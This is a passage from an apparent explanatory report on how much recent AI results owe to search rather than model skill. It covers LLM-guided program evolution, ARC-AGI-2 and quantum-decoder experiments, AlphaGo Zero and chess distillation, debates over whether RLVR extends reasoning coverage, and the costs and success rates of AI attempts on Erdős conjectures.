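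| Conventional machine-learning method | 23.8% |
| Model with no information about earlier designs | 16.7% |
| Random search | 13.3% |

Without information about earlier designs, the model was not significantly better than random search. With full test results, it succeeded four times as often. A conventional learner that could also use earlier results did much worse, so feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. The model seems to have helped mainly by using the feedback well. The comparison is imperfect because the study used three language models and scheduled them separately in each condition.

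The rules based on expert knowledge did nearly as well without any language model. They were also the only method whose best design so far was significantly better than random search's over the first 12 solver calls. The model's advantage is large over random search but only five percentage points over these rules. However, an expert had to know the field well enough to write the rules, which may not be possible for a new kind of problem.

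Random search needs an average of 7.5 solver calls to produce one acceptable design, while the model with full feedback needs 1.8. The model also uses about 12,000 tokens per acceptable design, so it saves money only if the roughly six solver calls it avoids cost more than those tokens. With a fast solver, random search would be cheaper.

The share of accepted designs can be the wrong measure if only the best design matters. The model that saw only the structure of earlier designs produced the best operator in the study, even though its acceptance rate was less than half that of the leading method. A single best result may be luck, but a method that reliably produces acceptable designs can stay too close to what already works.

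### When search without a model finds nothing

On the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the model was indispensable. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash write the rule as a program in a small language of 91 functions. The verifier ran each program on the example pairs, and an evolutionary search then changed and recombined the programs without calling the model again.

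The model solved an average of 49.2 of the 120 tasks when it wrote two programs per task. (ARC gives partial credit for tasks with several test grids.) Evolution starting from those programs raised the average to 58.4. Evolution without a language model, using the same 91 functions, solved none of the 120 tasks in three runs and never found a program that reproduced all the examples for any task.

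Evolution therefore added nine tasks when it started from the model's programs and none when it didn't. We would expect this if skill and search multiply each other. A longer search without the model might have solved a few tasks, but the budget probably wasn't the main limitation. Among the searches that did use the model's programs, 188 had reached their limits, and quadrupling those limits changed none of their results.

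The model did better still without programs or a verifier. When it predicted the output grids directly, with 12 samples per test grid and a majority vote, it solved 93 tasks under a stricter scoring rule that gives no partial credit. The best program method solved 68. The direct method was allowed somewhat more model calls, but much of the gap arose because the examples were a weak verifier. The program methods found programs that reproduced every example on 106 tasks, but many of these programs followed a wrong rule that happened to fit.

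Search without a language model worked much better on a second problem in the same study, designing quantum decoders. These algorithms use a code's measurements to work out how to correct errors. The researchers built a language of 38 operations from the components of published decoders. Evolution starting from random programs in this language produced decoders with error rates of 4.14% and 4.07%, compared with 5.45% for a reference decoder on the same test data.

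The difference probably comes from the scoring and the language the programs are written in. An ARC program gets no credit for an example until the whole output grid is right, so evolution from random programs has almost nothing to build on. A decoder gets credit for each error it corrects, and even a random combination of decoder components may correct some. For the decoders, human experts had already done much of what the model does for ARC.

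A language model still improved the decoders. In all five matched pairs of runs, starting from model-written programs gave a better result than starting from random ones. Starting from the model's programs never beat starting from the published decoders, so the model could replace only part of the experts' work.

The specialized language also limited the model. On a second test set, AlphaEvolve reached an error rate of 4.26% when it had to use the 38 operations and 1.95% when it could write ordinary Python. The Python decoder was the most accurate that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured on that set, but it took 168 milliseconds per run, which is too slow for fast real-time correction. A language that makes random search feasible can exclude a skilled model's best ideas, in which case a substitution test in that language will understate what the model can do.

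### Stronger and weaker models in the same harness

Replacing a model with random search shows whether the model matters at all, but knowing what a somewhat better model adds is more useful for predicting progress.

The early evidence was mixed. The FunSearch paper compared its usual model, Codey, with the open-source model StarCoder and reported that the choice mattered little as long as the model had trained on enough code. AlphaEvolve, however, got worse results on matrix multiplication and on a problem about touching spheres when it used only a small model, and also when it kept its usual models but ran without evolution. Model choice may have mattered more for AlphaEvolve because its model could rewrite much more of the code, which gave a better model more opportunity to help, while FunSearch asked only for a short function inside a human-written program.

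A 2026 comparison on ARC-AGI-2 supports this explanation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated their main tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, changing nothing else in the method. The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 120, with partial credit.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, one sample per test grid | 63.8 | 94.9 |
| One program | 41.8 | 47.2 |
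| Two programs | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| Two programs, then evolution | 58.4 | 63.6 |

The newer model solved 31 more tasks when it answered directly, but only five or six more when it had to write programs in the special language. With two programs per task, evolution added more solved tasks than the newer model did. When the models wrote ordinary Python instead, the newer model added about seven tasks and evolution added six. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Either model may have seen the public test tasks during training, which would inflate the direct-answer scores in particular.

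Some comparisons between models change too many other things to be informative. In the quantum-code study, three stronger models used together reached a sum of k of only 464, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash reached 704. But the stronger models had about 16,000 evaluations, and Flash had over 213,000. With a larger archive and about 50,000 evaluations, the same three models also reached 704. They used fewer evaluations than Flash to get there, but their run cost about $50, compared with about $15 for Flash.

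Gupta and colleagues compared 30 harnesses and found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. This is still the clearest evidence that model strength matters within a fixed harness.

### When the model plans the search

In AgentDiscover, a coding agent makes the decisions that other harnesses leave to a fixed rule. It starts each session with a description of the task and a summary of a database that contains every earlier candidate, the idea behind it and its score. The agent queries this database and writes any tools it needs, then submits a candidate and predicts its score. The server returns the actual score, the distance from the target and the number of submissions left. When the agent stops making progress, or its history grows too long to keep rereading, it records a lesson and ends the session. A new agent continues with the same database and tools,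 but not the old agent's chain of reasoning.

The database can reproduce the selection rules of ordinary harnesses. One query returns the best candidate for each idea, as MAP-Elites does, and another returns the information tree search uses to choose a parent. Farahbakhsh and colleagues collected more than 2,500 queries from the runs. The most common listed how often the agents had tried each idea and how well it had done. Some queries had no equivalent in a fixed rule. On one mathematical problem, for example, an agent searched the lessons from all past sessions for algorithms that several of them had recommended but no candidate had used.

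One test was to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The table gives the fewest processor cycles each system reached with Claude Opus 5 for a given amount spent on the model. CORAL is another system in which coding agents run the search.

| System | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
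| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the other systems did with $100. In a second run of each system, AgentDiscover reached 1,010 cycles and EvoX, again the best of the others, reached 1,139.

On five past programming contests, AgentDiscover's programs beat those of CORAL, EvoX and OpenEvolve at equal spending of $120 to $200 per contest. Its scores would have placed first among the human competitors in all five contests, compared with three for CORAL and one for OpenEvolve. AgentDiscover also beat CORAL at equal spending on nine tasks in biology, mathematics, algorithm design and programming for graphics processors. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated runs on nine of their tasks, AgentDiscover had the best average on every one, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

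AgentDiscover led on seven of eleven further tasks and tied for the best result on the other four. This comparison is weaker because it limited each system to 100 candidates instead of a fixed sum of money. An AgentDiscover agent can run many experiments before it submits one candidate, whereas an ordinary harness counts every program the model writes as a candidate.

It is less clear that planning made the difference. The agent also has tools and can test its ideas before submitting them, so its submissions may be better even if the agent plans no better than a fixed rule. A cleaner test would keep the agent and its tools but let a fixed rule choose which candidate to improve.

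Other results suggest that letting agents control the search is not enough to improve performance. CORAL also lets agents decide what to try, but it did worse than EvoX on the processor task. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), seven of ten agent loops for discovering patterns in DNA failed to beat independent attempts with the same model and prompt.

### Is planning search or skill?

If we count everything that happens between attempts as search, the agent's planning is search. But its quality depends on the model, just as the quality of a candidate does. One way to separate the two is to allow the chance of success to change from one attempt to the next. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ after all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

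1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

The amount of search is the number of attempts. A good planner learns from failures, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If that chance never changes, an agent that makes up to 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the overall chance is 90%. Both systems have the same pass@1 and the same number of attempts, so the difference comes from skill at choosing the next attempt.

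Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested one part of this skill with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the search agent on a scheduling task. They copied runs partway through and had the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 review each copy's past sessions and write advice on how to search. Opus could not see the candidate programs, and its advice was about how to think about the problem. Haiku then continued both the original run and the advised copy. Within two candidates, Haiku beat the previous best score in 73% of 15 cases with the advice and in 33% without it. After two more sessions, the advised copy was ahead in ten cases, tied in two and behind in three.

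Better guidance can thus improve a search even when a weaker model writes all the candidates. However, the 15 cases came from only five original runs, and Haiku might also have gained something from reviewing its own sessions. To measure the effect of planning separately, an experimenter would need to test both models in both roles at equal total cost.

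## How training turns the results of search into skill

Once a search has found a good answer, a developer can train the model on it so the model needs fewer attempts next time. Game-playing programs have improved this way since at least 2017, and developers now train language models in a similar way.

### The loop in game play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go given only the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

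The program uses the network to guide a lookahead. From the current position it follows a line of moves, each time choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

P is the probability the network gave the move, N is how often the search has tried it, and Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through that move. The bonus U directs the search first to moves with a high P and shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates Q for each move that led there. After 1,600 simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

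The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 70% of its simulations on it after looking further ahead. Training raises the 10% towards 70%, so the network is more likely to propose such a move without lookahead. The next round of search starts from this better network and finds even better moves. *Expert iteration* is the general name for this loop, according to *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). The search is the slow expert that improves individual decisions, and the network is the fast apprentice that learns to make similar decisions elsewhere.

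The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of lookahead per move, it reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. Lookahead still added more than 2,000 points, even though the network had learned from so many searches.

### Exchanging training for search

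Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much less search a better-trained network needs. He trained about 200 networks on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and saved copies at many stages of training. On a 9×9 board, these copies searched between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

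This surprised Jones, who had thought search needed much less compute than training for the same improvement. His explanation is that search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up. But the program is trained only once and searches at every move. If training takes T units of compute and all the search the program will ever do takes S, then ten times the training changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15. The new total is lower if S is more than about 9.6 times T, so extra training saves compute for a program that will play a great many games. The ratio between training and search comes from small networks and one simple game, and it could be quite different for a language model.

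### Chess without a search tree

A network can also learn from another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion training examples and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel processing. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

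The table gives ratings from a tournament among programs. When they searched, AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo Zero) and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source engine of the same type) used 400 simulations per move.

| Network | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher, Stockfish) |

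In each row, search is worth between 400 and 500 rating points. With a gap of 412 points, Ruoss and colleagues' network would score about 9% against its teacher. The same network reached 2,895 in fast online games against people, a grandmaster-level rating on that site, but ratings from different groups of opponents aren't comparable. The network compares about 30 moves in a typical position, so it arguably still does a very shallow search.

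Later work improved the networks without making search unnecessary. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a new type of network and trained it on the moves that the engine's search had favoured. The engine, which still searches, gained more than 100 points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine built with limited computing power that reaches 1,658 with the network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

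*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) applies the loop to written explanations. A language model explains a chess position, then explains three positions that could follow, and uses those explanations to write a better one for the first position. The next version of the model trains on the new explanation unless Stockfish rates its recommended move as worse than the move the old explanation recommended.

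### The same loop for language models

Developers train reasoning models mainly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. They start from a *base model*, which has not yet had this training. The model makes a group of attempts at each training problem, and a verifier marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

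A common method, GRPO, gives each attempt the weight

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's mark, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the marks in its group. If one of 16 attempts is right, its weight is 3.9 and each wrong attempt gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every mark equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the verifier. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the least likely to teach it anything.

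If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

A group of 16 attempts at a problem gives a useful signal if it contains both successes and failures. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of such a group is 81% at p = 0.1, 15% at p = 0.01 and 1.6% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, the model needs an average of about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful signal. Problems that the model solves about half the time are the most likely to give a signal, and those it always solves give none.

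Game programs largely avoid this difficulty. When a program plays itself at Go, one side wins however badly both play, so the program always has something to learn from. Lookahead also provides a target for every move, usually better than the network's own choice. In standard RLVR, the search is only repeated sampling, and the model learns from a selection of its own attempts.

### New ability or likelier answers?

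Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the coverage of models before and after training. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on mathematics, and models with 7 and 14 billion on programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

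In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with one attempt and with 256.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
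| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt while lowering its coverage with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.9, but it also makes the model's answers less varied, and the second probability falls to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, while coverage with 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

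Something like this seems to have happened on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of them with many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit of what RLVR can achieve. That conclusion depends on the number of attempts, because "cannot solve" only means that a certain number of attempts all failed. If training raised the chance of success per attempt from one in a billion to one in ten, most people would call that a new ability, even though the base model could already have produced the solution.

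### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that coverage gives base models too much credit because it counts lucky answers reached through faulty reasoning. The paper's measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the chain of thought) are right. On this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

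They also proved that RLVR can reward good reasoning even though the verifier sees only the answers. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share c of attempts reason correctly, the average weight of these attempts in a large group is

(1 − c)(α − β) / s,

which is positive, while the average for faulty reasoning is −c(α − β) / s. Training therefore tends to make correct reasoning more common. The proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers, however, so it says nothing about problems the model never solves.

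Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems, where guessing hardly helps.

The CoT-Pass@K result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose reliability Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand on some examples. If the judge sometimes accepts faulty reasoning, this should mostly raise the base model's score, since the base model presumably produces more of it. But if the judge rejects valid solutions because they are untidy, as base models' solutions often are, the trained model's lead would be misleading.

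### Problems gained and lost

The findings of Yue and colleagues may also reflect training that was too short. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that longer, carefully controlled training extends what a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, includes measures to keep the model's attempts varied over a long run. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters and several other trained models with up to 14 billion. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in most comparisons, and recorded which questions it solved before and after training.

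Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. A question that a model solves once in thousands of attempts may go unsolved in a second test by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the difference suggests that training narrowed the range of questions the model could solve. Still, the 48 gains are evidence that training can enable a model to solve new problems, and 39 of them were outside mathematics, where the starting model may have had less practice.

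Training also made many problems much easier for the model without changing which ones it could solve. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts. A person using the model would notice this gain far more than a loss that appears only after thousands of attempts.

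Reinforcement learning on a chess network showed a similar limit. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a network that had learned from Leela's search and trained it further through self-play without lookahead. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The right move was already the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it had failed. Training recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

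AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random play, with no prior skill. The length of training surely explains part of the difference, but AlphaGo Zero also used lookahead to find moves to which its network gave low probability. This suggests that RLVR could extend a model's abilities further if some of the solutions came from something other than ordinary sampling.

### Moving the boundary

A stronger model can supply solutions to train on. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues compared learning from worked solutions with RLVR, using the same base model and problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, RLVR gave the higher success rate with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the model trained on worked solutions solved more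 problems with 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

Cai and colleagues combined the two methods in 2026. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model learned from those solutions before RLVR continued on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers ran this cycle three times on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

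The method raised coverage with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, averaged across the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 test problems that one of the base models could not solve, 226 became solvable after training with the method, while 38 others became unsolvable. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the ProRL comparison. Success with one attempt also improved on average, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it.

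These results show that the boundary can move, but not that RLVR alone moved it. Although the teacher provided few solutions, they may have taught the models approaches they would not have found themselves. The comparison with ordinary RLVR also changes both the teaching and the choice of problems at the same time.

Some of the base models also scored strangely low. One of them, the same 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 with 256 attempts. The test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably lowered its score, so part of the gain may have come from adapting to them.

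### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. In a conference talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, which they described as close to the frontier in reasoning and trained with RLVR alone. Given many attempts, the base model again matched or beat it, but the slides give no figures.

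Larger models may lose less coverage during training. The second ProRL model could no longer solve about 7% of the questions its starting model could solve, while the two models with 14 billion parameters lost about 1%. Those two also gained only 8 and 16 questions, and the models differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence about a model many times larger.

Leading developers generally don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer frontier models solve tasks that older ones could not, but the newer models may also have had better training before RLVR. A frontier developer can combine RLVR with teacher solutions, tools and new problems, so a limit on RLVR alone would not necessarily limit the whole training process.

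### Training on a single problem

Some systems train the model during the search, on the one problem they are trying to solve. Each attempt can then raise the chance that the next one succeeds. With a pass-or-fail verifier, a model that never succeeds learns nothing, so these systems need either easier versions of the problem or a score that ranks failed attempts by quality.

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for writing proofs in Lean. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of easier variants of the original statement and trains on the ones it proves, until it can prove the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking up to three days on some of them.

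TTT-Discover (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on its own scored attempts at a problem, for a few hundred dollars. Ordinary RLVR is designed to raise the average result, but a discovery needs only one excellent result, so TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts. On an Erdős problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

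ThetaEvolve (Wang et al., 2025) adds this kind of training to evolutionary code search. With a model of only 8 billion parameters, it slightly improved the best known packing of 26 circles. After training on one problem, the model also made faster progress on problems it had not trained on, so at least some of what it learned was general skill at improving programs. A developer could keep that skill for later searches.

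### Why the split keeps moving

The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 had a rating of 3,144, using lookahead on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without any lookahead. Play at this level required a great deal of lookahead in 2015, but training soon made most of it unnecessary.

Similarly, if training raises a language model's p on some kind of problem from 0.01 to 0.5, one attempt does about as well as 69 did before. The model's pass@1 score on a benchmark would then include successes that recently required a search. The developer can use the saved attempts on harder problems, where p is still low, and the successful ones become the next training data. Most of a system's best results may therefore depend on search every year, even though the model no longer needs it for the previous year's problems.

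If we count only the computation a model uses when it runs, we also leave out the search that went into its training and attribute the results of that search to the model's skill. Ruoss and colleagues' network chooses a chess move without a search tree, but only because Stockfish had already spent 8,864 days of computation on other positions.

Search turns into skill faster when what the model learns carries over to new problems. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the last 300 training steps raised one-attempt success by 16 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Much of what the model learned in those steps was probably specific to the training problems.

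## How much search stood behind recent AI results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A finished proof does not show whether the model found it on the first try or after thousands of failures. To estimate the amount of search, we need to know what the developer did before the successful attempt and what happened on the problems the model did not solve.

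### What an announcement leaves out

Terence Tao listed what developers usually leave out when they announce AI results in mathematics in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize. Developers announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems the developers tried. Announcements often omit the number of attempts and the cost. Outsiders also can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers don't systematically compare models on the same problems, which makes it hard to say when AI first became able to prove a given result.

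The number of problems tried is missing, so the success rate can't be calculated. Solving ten out of ten problems would be a very different achievement from solving ten out of 1,000. But knowing that number would not be enough to measure skill. A model that solves ten of 1,000 problems with one attempt at each may have a 1% chance of solving any of them, or it may be certain to solve those ten and unable to solve the rest. Running it again on the ten solved problems would distinguish the two cases.

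A developer can search across many problems, trying each once, or within one problem, trying it many times. Searching across problems measures the model's average chance of success on that list, provided the developer reports the failures. Success after a long search within one problem is much weaker evidence of the model's skill. If one of 10,000 attempts is known to have worked, the chance of success per attempt could be one in 10,000, but it could also be one in two if the developer didn't check the other attempts.

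### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, supplies most of the missing information. Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were then open, picking those he considered most difficult and interesting and requiring that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models worked without human help, but they could run programs and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

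A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per resolution. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so reporting only those would have made each resolution look more than forty times cheaper.

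These figures understate Astra's costs. Astra had no published prices during the test, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Each failed attempt actually cost between $545 and $572. With the larger budget this allowed, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, #1, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom leave it out of the benchmark score because it exceeded the $300 limit. At the actual prices, the whole run cost about $37,000 and resolved three conjectures, or roughly $12,000 for each.

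Conjecture #1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that, for any fraction, there are sets whose largest number is smaller than that fraction of 2^n.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra on the same conjectures again, less systematically and often with larger budgets. The table combines the completed attempts from both stages.

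| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The remaining seven conjectures had no repeated attempts that ran to completion. All the attempts together, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000. The attempts after the benchmark run added two resolutions, #548 and #571. Astra had already disproved #1 in the benchmark run, although the official score omits it. Subtracting the cost of the benchmark run leaves roughly $90,000 for each new resolution, more than seven times the cost per resolution in that run. We would expect such a rise when difficulty varies, because the easier conjectures are resolved first.

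### What the repeated attempts show

The repeated attempts show that Astra hardly needed search between attempts for #74 and #126. These conjectures attracted attention because Astra had solved them once, so a fair estimate leaves out one success for each. That leaves five successes in five attempts for #74 and three in three for #126. With 95% confidence, Astra's chance of success per attempt is at least 55% for #74 and 37% for #126.

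The other four models each failed in their one attempt at #74. If each had a 55% chance of success, all four would fail only about 4% of the time. Astra's advantage on this conjecture therefore probably comes from skill, although the 2-to-0 benchmark score alone would be weak evidence of that.

For #548 and #571, only one of the three attempts at each succeeded, so leaving out the success leaves two failures. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than one in three, and these two results may have depended on repeated attempts much more than the others did.

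A single attempt was itself a long search. The six successful attempts on #74 took 5 to 19 hours each, during which the agent could write programs and test parts of its proof in Lean. If each attempt had stopped at $100, only two of the six would have finished, and the average cost per success would have been about $265. With a limit of $300, all six finished, at an average of $159. Allowing longer runs therefore lowered the cost per success, though Astra had access to its remaining budget and might have worked differently with a smaller one.

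According to Adamczewski and Bloom's first reading, the six disproofs of #74 used three distinct arguments, and so did the four proofs of #126. Astra could therefore reach each answer in several ways, which may partly explain why it succeeded so reliably. Its two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same.

The failures say little about any particular conjecture. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of success per attempt, is

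1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 78% after two failures, 63% after three and 45% after five. Even when Astra has failed on a conjecture five times, it might be able to solve it in almost half of its attempts.

We can infer more from the 56 unresolved conjectures as a group than from any one of them, since Astra attempted each about three times on average. A conjecture with p = 1/3 has a 30% chance of remaining unresolved after three attempts. If #548 and #571 both had p = 1/3, there is probably about one more such conjecture among the 56. But many of the 56 could have p = 1%. Even if all of them did, there would be an 18% chance that all 172 attempts failed. We therefore can't tell from these results whether Astra would resolve a few more conjectures or many more with ten times the budget.

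### Easier lists and simpler agents

In an earlier test, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean library. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is close to Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, but the lists are not comparable, because the statements volunteers had formalized for the library included separate parts of problems and weaker variants. Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine statements as seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved only four.

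The same researchers resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9%. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that reuses these conjectures, the researchers started with 2,649 open conjectures, had a Gemini model select 500 that seemed interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof, and then dropped eight for technical reasons. The 9% is therefore a success rate on problems that a model had already judged promising. If none of the others could be solved, the rate for all 2,649 would be 1.7%.

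Tsoukalas and colleagues also found that a basic agent could repeat the Erdős successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems. The elaborate agent seems to have saved money without making new kinds of proof possible. In *OEIS Open*, neither a more elaborate agent nor the offline library of papers that FrontierMath Erdős later adopted improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. Similarly, in harness comparisons for evolutionary code search, simple methods often did about as well as complicated ones.

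### Problems that already have a proof

A model may fail on an open problem because it lacks skill or because the problem is far beyond any known method. The First Proof project avoids this ambiguity by using only problems that already have an unpublished proof, which the model can't have read.

The project's first batch, in early 2026, was an informal experiment that gave anyone a week to work on ten public problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the effort a "chaotic sprint" in which people broke the rules by prompting the model. That makes the results a poor measure of what the model could do alone.

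For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams, one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA, and one from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and received no human help after the problem statement, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). For seven of the ten problems, referees judged at least one solution to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions.

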